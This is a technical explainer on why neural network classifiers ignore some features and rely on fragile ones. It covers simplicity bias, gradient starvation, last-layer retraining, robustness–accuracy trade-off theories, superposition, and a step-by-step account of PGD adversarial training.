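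Each of the other 49 numbers predicts the class perfectly, but a classifier needs six thresholds to read it, because its values fall into seven separate bands, or slabs, that alternate between the two classes. The researchers also randomly rotated the data so that no single input to the network corresponds to one feature.

Without the simple feature, networks with one or two hidden layers learned the slabs and scored 100% on test data. With it, they scored only 94.0% to 94.9%. To see which features mattered, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from a random example. Randomizing the simple feature this way lowered accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, while randomizing all 49 slab features made no difference. A search over learning rates and three other training settings did not help.

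These results contradict the claim that networks use every pattern that would lower the loss. The networks classified 98% to 99.9% of their training examples correctly, more than the simple feature alone allows. Since they did not use the slabs, they had probably memorised most of the remaining examples using chance patterns.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect in pictures. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four common image classifiers, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and swapping the photographs at random did not affect their answers. Yet GoogLeNet, when trained on the photographs alone, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. Adversarial training on the artificial data made networks somewhat more robust, but they still ignored every slab feature.

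*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that experiments like these rely on partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The stacked pictures are also an extreme case, because the digit always predicts the label correctly.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation is that a feature learned early removes the error signal needed to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for the losses classifiers normally use.

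With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the margin m is the label multiplied by the network's output. It is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss and the size of its gradient are

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), gradient size = 1/(1 + e^m)

The gradient size measures how strongly an example pushes the network to raise that example's margin. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, a factor of about 75.

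Suppose a classifier adds two features, each multiplied by a weight. The strong feature is +5 for one class and −5 for the other, and the weak feature is +1 and −1. The sign of each feature always matches the class. Each training step increases a weight by the step size (0.4 here) times the gradient size times the size of the feature.

1. Both weights start at zero, so the margin is 0 and the gradient size is 0.5. The first step raises the strong feature's weight to 1 and the weak feature's weight to 0.2.
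2. The margin is now 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.2, and the gradient size has fallen to 0.0055. The second step adds only 0.0022 to the weak feature's weight.
3. Without the strong feature, the margin after the first step would be 0.2 and the gradient size 0.45. The second step would then add 0.18, about 80 times as much.

Longer training doesn't increase the weak feature's share of the margin. Both weights depend on the same shrinking signal, so that share stays at 0.2/5.2, or about 4%.

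Examples that the strong feature gets wrong produce much larger gradients. At a margin of −5 the gradient size is 0.993, so one such example has as much influence as about 150 examples at a margin of +5. A network can learn a harder feature from these examples, or it can memorise them, as the networks trained on slabs probably did.

Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens with two coupled features in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its weights. It also proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. This keeps the margins small, so the examples continue to provide an error signal.

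The paper tests spectral decoupling on coloured digits, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test, spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, and a network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0%. With spectral decoupling, the network still learned the colour but was less confident about it, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. However, the researchers chose the training settings using the test condition, which wouldn't be possible for someone who didn't know the shortcut in advance.

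### The order in which networks learn statistics

In real pictures, simple features include low-order statistics. First-order statistics are each pixel's average value across a class, and second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks learn lower-order statistics before higher-order ones.

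Their first test changed the first- and second-order statistics of photographs in one class to match another class, while changing each picture as little as possible. A network that uses only these statistics should label the edited pictures as the other class. On CIFAR-10, a ConvNeXt V2 network did so for more than 40% of them after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training, such edits often produced the other class's label at a rate below chance.

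The second test used artificial pictures that matched a class in their low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. The CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like cars or birds, yet networks could classify many of them early in training and mostly lost this ability later. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on pictures that matched only first-order statistics than on pictures that also matched second-order statistics. Network size made little difference.

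Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in the Pythia language models, which first learned how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurs and then which tokens follow each other. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image-generating networks start with pairwise statistics and begin to use higher-order ones after about 1,000 training steps.

This order may come partly from the data. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that low-order statistics can describe many of the frequent patterns in natural data. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) removed differences in low-order statistics between the classes. Its stronger method sometimes backfired because it added information about the class to the higher-order statistics, and networks learned to use that information after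 many passes through the data. Networks may therefore start using a hard-to-learn pattern late in training, especially if easier ones are missing.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule p has a total cost of

L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by the rule's errors. For example, suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and costs 0.3 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper up to 4,500 examples, and the shape rule is cheaper beyond that.

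In their experiments with coloured digits, networks changed features in the order this theory predicts. But more data doesn't always lead to better features. The theory predicts that, with enough examples, a network will also learn complicated cues that work only in the places where the data were collected. The researchers represented these cues with small watermarks.

### Represented and used features

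So far, "unused" has meant that changing a feature doesn't change the network's answer. The network may still represent the feature, meaning that its internal numbers contain the information in a form that a simple classifier, called a probe, can read. If it does, researchers can bring the feature into use without retraining the whole network.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such features in stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. They trained a network on pictures with a digit on top and an item of clothing below, each of which predicted the label perfectly. When the two halves disagreed in test pictures, the network's prediction always matched the digit. But a probe could identify the clothing with high accuracy from the output of the network's last convolutional layer.

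With cars and trucks below the digits, the probe did much worse when the digit indicated the correct label in every training picture. When the digit indicated the wrong label in 1% of them, the probe was almost as accurate as a network trained on the photographs alone. This fits the gradient calculation above, in which a few exceptions provide most of the error signal. It also shows that the most extreme result depends heavily on the shortcut never failing.

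To bring a represented feature into use, Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Keep all the layers except the last one, and leave their weights unchanged.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. With land and water birds, for example, half of each kind should appear against water.
4. Train a new last layer on this set.

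The new layer can only give different weights to the numbers it receives, so it can't create features that need further processing. The table shows results on four datasets, each with a known shortcut. The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy among groups of test examples with the same label and shortcut feature, such as land birds on water.

| Task and shortcut | Worst group, standard | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, standard | Average, last layer retrained |
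|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, from background (Waterbirds) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair, from gender (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between sentences, from negation words (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments, from groups mentioned (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These gains are good evidence that the networks already represented the features they needed. The gains don't show where the features came from, because all four networks had been pretrained on other data. The Waterbirds network, for instance, started from ImageNet weights and probably had useful bird features already. Average accuracy falls because the shortcut helps on the most common kinds of example.

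Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with repainted textures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues got by training the whole network on such pictures. So the network already had some shape information that its last layer gave little weight, but much of the rise to 81% required new features.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why the method works by varying how often the shortcut failed in each stage of training. Retraining generally helped only if the data used for it was better balanced than the original training data. Anyone using the method therefore needs examples where the shortcut fails, or a way to give such examples more weight. The result doesn't weaken the evidence that the network represents the features.

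The last layer has its own simplicity bias. Training usually penalises large weights, so a feature that varies ten times as much as another needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, and its penalty is a hundred times smaller. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by rescaling the network's internal numbers so that all directions vary equally. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without using any information about the shortcut, but it made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut may not be a simple feature.

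### Unused information in large pretrained models

Work on large models supports the distinction between representing a feature and using it, although it mostly concerns how trained models answer questions. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared vision-language models' answers with the information that could be read from their internal representations of images, and found that the models underused this information on all four tasks. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), such models are much better at matching objects or faces that have familiar names, even when the models' internal representations contain enough information to match unfamiliar ones.

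A successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses what the probe finds, as *CueClash* (2026) notes, so researchers also edit the model's internal numbers and check whether the answer changes. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), probes recovered facts about pictures of flowcharts that the models often got wrong when asked. Editing several of these signals changed the answers, so a model can use a signal and still answer incorrectly. The problem also occurs with text. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that openly available language models could represent new meanings defined in a prompt but had difficulty applying them.

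There is less evidence that the extreme simplicity bias in Shah and colleagues' data occurs in large models. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) warns that common measures, which test how much a model's output changes with its input, can fail to distinguish a complex model from a simple one that gives large outputs. Remedies for the bias may not work in other settings. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis got networks to learn from the photographs in the stacked pictures, but in language modelling, several methods for learning more varied features did no better than combining independently trained networks.

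Simplicity bias isn't always harmful. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attribute it to the ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers and that sets negative numbers to zero. When they let training find a better function for image tasks, the result was almost the same as the ReLU or one of its variants. Some other tasks benefited from functions that favour more complex rules.

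### Easy to learn and easy to see

How easily a network learns a feature has little to do with how visible the feature is to people. A weighted sum of pixel values can detect a fixed pattern, however faint, but recognising a truck from different angles takes many more steps. A network can therefore use a pattern too faint for people to see while ignoring an obvious truck. In the planted-noise experiments, the faint pattern had the same role as the digit in the stacked pictures, and the visible objects had the role of the trucks.

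The artificial CIFAR-10 pictures made by Belrose and colleagues are another example, since networks could classify them before learning much about real objects. But invisible patterns are not always easy to learn. Networks usually memorise sample noise only late in training.

Someone who suspects that a classifier leaves a useful feature unused can start by randomly swapping that feature between test images. If the classifier's predictions don't change, they can train a probe on its activations, using examples in which the shortcut it relies on instead doesn't predict the label. If the probe works, retraining the last layer may be enough to make the classifier use the feature. If the probe fails, but a new network can learn the feature when the shortcut is absent, the classifier probably needs different training data or a different training method.

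## Why fragile features are learned and what giving them up should cost

Standard training can leave a reliable feature unused, as it did with the trucks under the digits, so it isn't obvious why it so often picks up fragile ones. It may learn them because they raise accuracy, in which case a network that gives them up to become robust loses some accuracy. But they may instead come from small impurities that training leaves in the weights, or from the way a network packs many features into few dimensions. If they never improved accuracy, removing them should not reduce it.

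### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple model in which the accuracy lost by becoming robust is easy to calculate. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

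Averaging makes the weak features much more useful. The average of all 10,000 still has mean 0.03·y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that predicts y from the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is tiny compared with a weak feature's standard deviation but twice its mean. Shifting every weak feature against the label moves their average from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and the classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the attack changes each weak feature's usefulness from 0.03 to −0.03 and the strong feature's from 0.90 to 0.84.

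Whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. The table shows how often each simple rule is right when the attacker makes the worst allowed change.

| Budget ε | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

Above a budget of about 0.014, the strong feature alone does better under attack. Switching to it costs 4.9 points of clean accuracy.

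A cleverer classifier might try to combine the two rules, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that this can't help much once ε is at least 2η. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ·p/(1 − p)

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% allows at most 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature reaches by itself.

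The proof compares attacked examples with ordinary ones that look the same. Suppose the label is +1, the strong feature is right, and the attacker has reversed the weak features. The result looks like an ordinary example with the label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, so getting one right means getting the other wrong. The strong and weak features conflict in 5% of ordinary examples but in 95% of attacked ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong about 1% of ordinary examples, which is at most a fifth of the conflicts. It can then be right about at most a fifth of the conflicts among attacked examples, or 19% of all attacked examples. More training data would not change this limit, because it follows from the distribution itself.

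The choice of loss determines whether a linear classifier gives up some clean accuracy for robustness. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 for this d), minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% for both.

The same reasoning suggests a way to estimate, before any adversarial training, how much clean accuracy a model would lose on real data by giving up fragile features. One would measure how strongly each feature correlates with the label, drop those that the budget could reverse, train in the standard way on the rest, and compare the clean accuracy with that of a model trained on all the features. Tsipras and colleagues did something close to this with a linear classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens by their pixels. Standard training on only the well-correlated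 pixels gave a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust. But the method needs a list of features, and nobody has one for a deep network, so it can't give a reliable figure for photographs.

### Does the model describe photographs?

In the model, robustness lowers accuracy because the best robust rule is wrong 5% of the time. If some robust rule were almost always right, a classifier could give up the weak features and lose almost no accuracy. Human sight seems to be such a rule for photographs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that if people can't notice the allowed changes, they are by definition an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks,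 possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Even where a perfect robust rule exists, current networks may still need fragile features to reach their present accuracy.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in four datasets. If they are far enough apart, no attacker within the budget can turn one into another. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031 (8/255). In the other three datasets, the classes were at least three times the budget apart after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

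Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes always allow a perfect robust classifier, which assigns each picture to the class of its nearest example. In CIFAR-10, training pictures of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and an attack moves a picture by at most 0.031. An attacked training picture is therefore still at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every training picture of another class, so the classifier labels it correctly. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

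This is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not whole distributions. A sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Any two examples differ by random amounts in 10,000 weak features, so even the closest pair among 50,000 examples would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. Yet in that model, giving up the weak features unavoidably lowers accuracy. The loss depends on η, the average difference in a feature between classes, and the distance between individual examples is very little guide to η.

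After Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it classified 93% of its training pictures correctly under attack but only 43.5% of the test pictures. On unmodified pictures, the gap between training and test accuracy was 16 points, compared with 6 for standard training. Adding dropout helped on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where it raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy by less than two points and left robust accuracy about the same. So a large part of the problem is that robustness on the training pictures doesn't carry over to new ones, which could mean there are too few training pictures.

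### Would more data remove the price?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a model in which an accurate, robust classifier exists but takes many examples to find. Each example is a list of d numbers. The class shifts each number up or down by about 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of the order of d^(1/4), or about 10 for d = 10,000, hides the shift. A single training example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy. The resulting weights are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up all 10,000 numbers. An attacker can stop them from cancelling by moving every number slightly against its weight. To withstand this, the classifier needs enough examples to average the noise out of each weight, and their number grows roughly as

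n ≈ ε²·√d

ignoring constants and a factor of log d. No training method or type of classifier can do much better. With a fixed budget, making the inputs a hundred times longer multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten.

For some data, a robust classifier needs no more training examples than an ordinary one. If every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value, which undoes any small change. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why robust classification is so much easier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, than on CIFAR-10.

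*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that data are the bottleneck, using networks whose output can change no faster than their input. The additional pictures may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), Zhai, Cai and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts: how often the attack changes the answer, and how often the answer was wrong to begin with. Measuring the first part requires no labels.

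A shortage of data can also explain why *clean* accuracy falls. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a small linear example. Suppose the correct output is 1 times the first input, plus 0 times the second, plus some unknown multiple of the third. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight. Training finds the smallest weights that fit this example, so it sets the first two to 0, although the first should be 1.

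Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, as a stand-in for the altered examples in adversarial training, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but creates an error of 0.5 in the second. If the average squares of the first two inputs are 1 and 4, the average squared error on new examples rises from 1 to 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25. The true rule fits both training examples perfectly, and the added one does harm only because there are too few others to correct the error it creates in the second weight.

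On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. They also used a standard network to label 500,000 more pictures. Adding these to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. But standard training with the same extra pictures reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap only shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

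Other results suggest that more data can widen the gap. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training pictures were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that extra data can widen the gap in two simple models, and work out when it starts to shrink again. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) may reconcile these findings. As Raghunathan and colleagues summarise it, the gap first grows and then shrinks to nothing if the attacker is weak, but it persists if the attacker can change the true answer. The experiments might conflict because they cover different parts of that curve.

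Both views predict the large drop from training to test accuracy under attack, so the drop cannot show which is right. Even in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the examples are so far apart that a large network could memorise them robustly and then fail on new ones. Measuring the accuracy gap between standard and robust training at very large amounts of data would distinguish the views. On CIFAR-10, extra images clearly narrow this gap, but none of these experiments shows it reaching zero.

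### Small mixtures left in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give a different reason for fragility. Under their explanation, fragility would persist even with unlimited data, but it could be removed without reducing accuracy. They analyse a small network with one hidden layer. Each input is a sum of about k patterns from a dictionary of d patterns, plus noise, where k is much smaller than d. A weighted sum of the patterns present determines the label. Photographs are similar in that each contains only a few of the many possible edges and textures.

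Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, after standard training, many hidden neurons have weights of roughly this form:

w ≈ M_j + (k/d)·(sum of ±M_i over all other patterns i)

Here M_j is the pattern that the neuron detects. The rest is a "dense mixture" containing a small amount of every other pattern, with signs that depend on which class each pattern supports. An ordinary input contains few patterns, so it barely affects the mixture. An attacker can add a little of every pattern, and per unit length this change affects the mixture about √d times as strongly as an ordinary input does, or 100 times for d = 10,000.

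The mixtures come from the training procedure. Each step moves a neuron's weights in whatever direction correlates with the label at that moment. The signed sum of all the patterns always has some correlation with the label, so a little of it accumulates in every neuron. It hardly affects how the neuron responds to ordinary inputs, so training doesn't remove it. This happens even without wrong labels or chance patterns in a small sample, which caused the fragility in Nakkiran's black and white images.

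Adversarial training removes the mixtures because it produces inputs that activate them. In the model, robust accuracy rises from almost zero to almost perfect while the weights change only slightly. Clean accuracy stays almost perfect because the pure patterns are enough to determine the label. This works only if the network can ignore weak signals. A linear classifier can't, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it remains vulnerable to attacks of the same size however it learns.

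They found some of the predicted effects in AlexNet and ResNet-34. Most neurons kept weights close to their old ones during adversarial training (they suggest a correlation of 0.8 as a guide), whereas the weights of different neurons had little in common. Attacks on the standard networks looked like noise, and attacks on the adversarially trained ones looked more like parts of real pictures. But they started adversarial training from the standard network's weights, which makes a small change more likely. The ResNet-34's clean accuracy also fell from just over 80% to just over 65%, which the theory doesn't predict. In its summary of the work, Microsoft Research describes the finding as still very provisional and notes that natural images have much richer structure than the model.

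### Features that share dimensions

The patterns in that model are all at right angles to one another, so the mixtures can't be a result of features overlapping. In superposition, overlap is the whole problem. Suppose each feature i has its own direction vᵢ of length 1 in a layer of the network, and that the layer's internal numbers h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature. Reading out feature j gives

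vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct reading and the sum is interference. If the directions are at right angles, every vⱼ·vᵢ is zero and there is no interference. But a layer with 400 internal numbers can have at most 400 such directions, so if it stores more features, some of their directions must overlap.

This usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one picture. Suppose 400 other features each have an overlap of 0.05 or −0.05 with feature j. If a picture contains ten of them at strength 1, their effects partly cancel, and the interference is typically about 0.16. But an attacker who changes all 400 by only 0.05, each in the harmful direction, adds interference of 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if feature j were fully present.

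Gorton and Lewis tested this explanation on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 internal numbers and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores. The error an attacker could cause rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The evidence for cause and effect is good but not conclusive, because making features rarer also changes the data. Some adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must also matter.

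Nobody can count the features in a real network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis measured the error of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's internal numbers from a few entries in a long list of features. With the same number of entries, the error was lower for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for a standard one. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training may also make the internal numbers vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much.

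They also found that a picture altered by PGD activated about 351 of the autoencoder's features in the last block of layers, compared with 126 for an ordinary picture. Interference would produce this increase, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may also need more features to describe any unusual input. The ResNet-18 experiments test only whether adversarial training changes the proxy, so they can't show that reducing superposition would make the network robust.

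Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted individual attacks. In their artificial task, each class has its own input numbers, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so they could check that an attack had not changed the true answer. A linear network had to pass the information through fewer internal numbers than there were classes. To turn source class s into target class t, the best change of a given ℓ2 length is

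δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W holds the weights from the inputs to the internal numbers, and w_s and w_t are the weights that read out the two classes. The attack therefore also changes the inputs of unrelated classes, in proportion to their overlap with w_t − w_s.

The attacks that PGD found pointed in nearly the predicted direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This close match is largely expected because the network is linear, and a linear network's weights always determine the direction of the best attack, with or without superposition.

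Their other results are better evidence. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. With a fixed number of internal numbers, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose. Transfer between networks increased with the similarity of their feature arrangements, from 5% when the inputs were independent and the arrangements varied freely to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time.

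Stevinson and colleagues then put a similar bottleneck before the last layer of a vision transformer. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", and they tested whether the last layer's weights could predict such side effects. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.89 when the bottleneck had two numbers, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Clean accuracy was 58.7% with two numbers and 89.3% with ten, so the theory worked best on a network too inaccurate to be of much practical use. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect without a bottleneck. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. These image tests cover only the last layer, and overlap in earlier layers could matter more.

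Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its fragile features and so has fewer to store. The experiment used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 features built to be robust and 70 built to be fragile. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 fragile features at all four sparsity levels. Standard training dropped none at two of those levels.

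The match is exact, but the experiment's design made it likely. The fragile features had an amplitude of 0.2 and the others 6.0, a ratio of one to thirty. Because the loss squares each error, losing a fragile feature adds about 1/900 as much to the loss as losing a robust one. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average length of an input, or about 1 with these settings. That is roughly five times the largest value a fragile feature could have, so keeping such features would have helped very little. The task was also to reconstruct the inputs rather than predict labels, so "fragile" here means low in amplitude. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up only approximates the features described by Ilyas and colleagues, and chose a narrow range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than standard training.

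### Predictions that separate the explanations

All of these causes could operate in the same network, but they imply different ways to reduce the fragility and different losses from doing so.

| Cause of fragility | Distinctive prediction | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak but useful features | Standard training on strongly correlated features alone gives a robust, less accurate classifier | Remains with unlimited data |
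| Too little data | More pictures, even unlabelled ones, narrow the gap | Approaches zero |
| Dense mixtures in the weights | Small corrections to existing neurons are enough, even though more data would not help standard training | None |
| Superposition | A wider layer is more robust with the same data, and its weights predict which unrelated classes an attack affects | Smaller in a larger network |

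Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy if superposition is the main cause, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. The trade-off applies to a network of a fixed size, so a larger network should recover some of the lost accuracy.

The relabelling test can't distinguish weak useful features, dense mixtures and superposition. All three involve directions that have some connection with the label, so a second network could learn something about real pictures from any of them. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks are more informative. Weak useful features and dense mixtures both come from the data, so an attack on them should work on any network trained on the same data. Superposition allows attacks that work on only one network, because two networks can store the same features in different arrangements.

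Before training a large network, researchers can run a pilot study with small ones to estimate roughly how much clean accuracy robust training will lose. They can train standard and robust versions on a quarter, half and all of the data, then repeat the largest run with wider layers. If the gap in clean accuracy narrows as the data grow, collecting more pictures is probably worthwhile, and if it narrows with width, a larger network should help. If neither narrows the gap, it is sensible to assume that the robust network will lose about as much accuracy at full size as it did in the pilot.

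## Adversarial training step by step

Standard training lowers the loss on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows, so a pattern that an attacker can reverse stops being worth using. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single objective, and most later methods are variations on it:

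min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(f(x + δ), y)]

As before, θ stands for the network's weights and Δ(x) for the changes within the budget. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer part is ordinary training on the pictures the attack produces. If the true maximum is low for a picture, no allowed change to it can fool the network, whichever method the attacker uses.

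Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on PGD to get close to it.

### The algorithm

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures, usually 128, with the usual random flips and crops.
2. Add a random change within the budget to every pixel value.
3. Run the altered pictures through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
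4. Move every value one small step in that direction. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, without changing the weights.
6. Compute the loss on the final altered pictures with their correct labels, and update the weights once to lower it.
7. Discard the altered pictures and start again with the next batch.

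The altered pictures are now of little use because the attack fitted them to the old weights. In adversarial training, PGD raises the loss for the correct class and the label stays correct, whereas in the relabelling test PGD lowered the loss for a chosen wrong class.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, one PGD step is

x′ ← Π[x′ + (2/255)·sign(∇L(f(x′), y))]

∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Only its sign matters, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. Π pulls the result back inside the budget. Suppose a red value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the random start moves it to 123. If the gradient stays positive, the next three steps take it to 125, 127 and 129, and Π cuts 129 back to 128. Moving a value from one edge of the budget to the other takes eight steps, so ten steps are enough to get anywhere in the allowed range.

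Each PGD step needs one gradient computation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ten steps plus the weight update make 11 computations per batch, compared with one in standard training. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, used these settings for 110 passes through CIFAR-10. At 391 batches per pass, this took about 43,000 weight updates and 430,000 extra gradient computations. The 11 computations per batch are consistent with *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), which describes PGD training as often needing ten times as much computation as standard training.

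### Does PGD find the worst change?

Step 6 treats the picture that PGD found as if it were the worst one. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the true maximum also gives the right direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

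They also tested how much the random start matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. One random start per batch is enough in training, since each picture gets a new one on the next pass.

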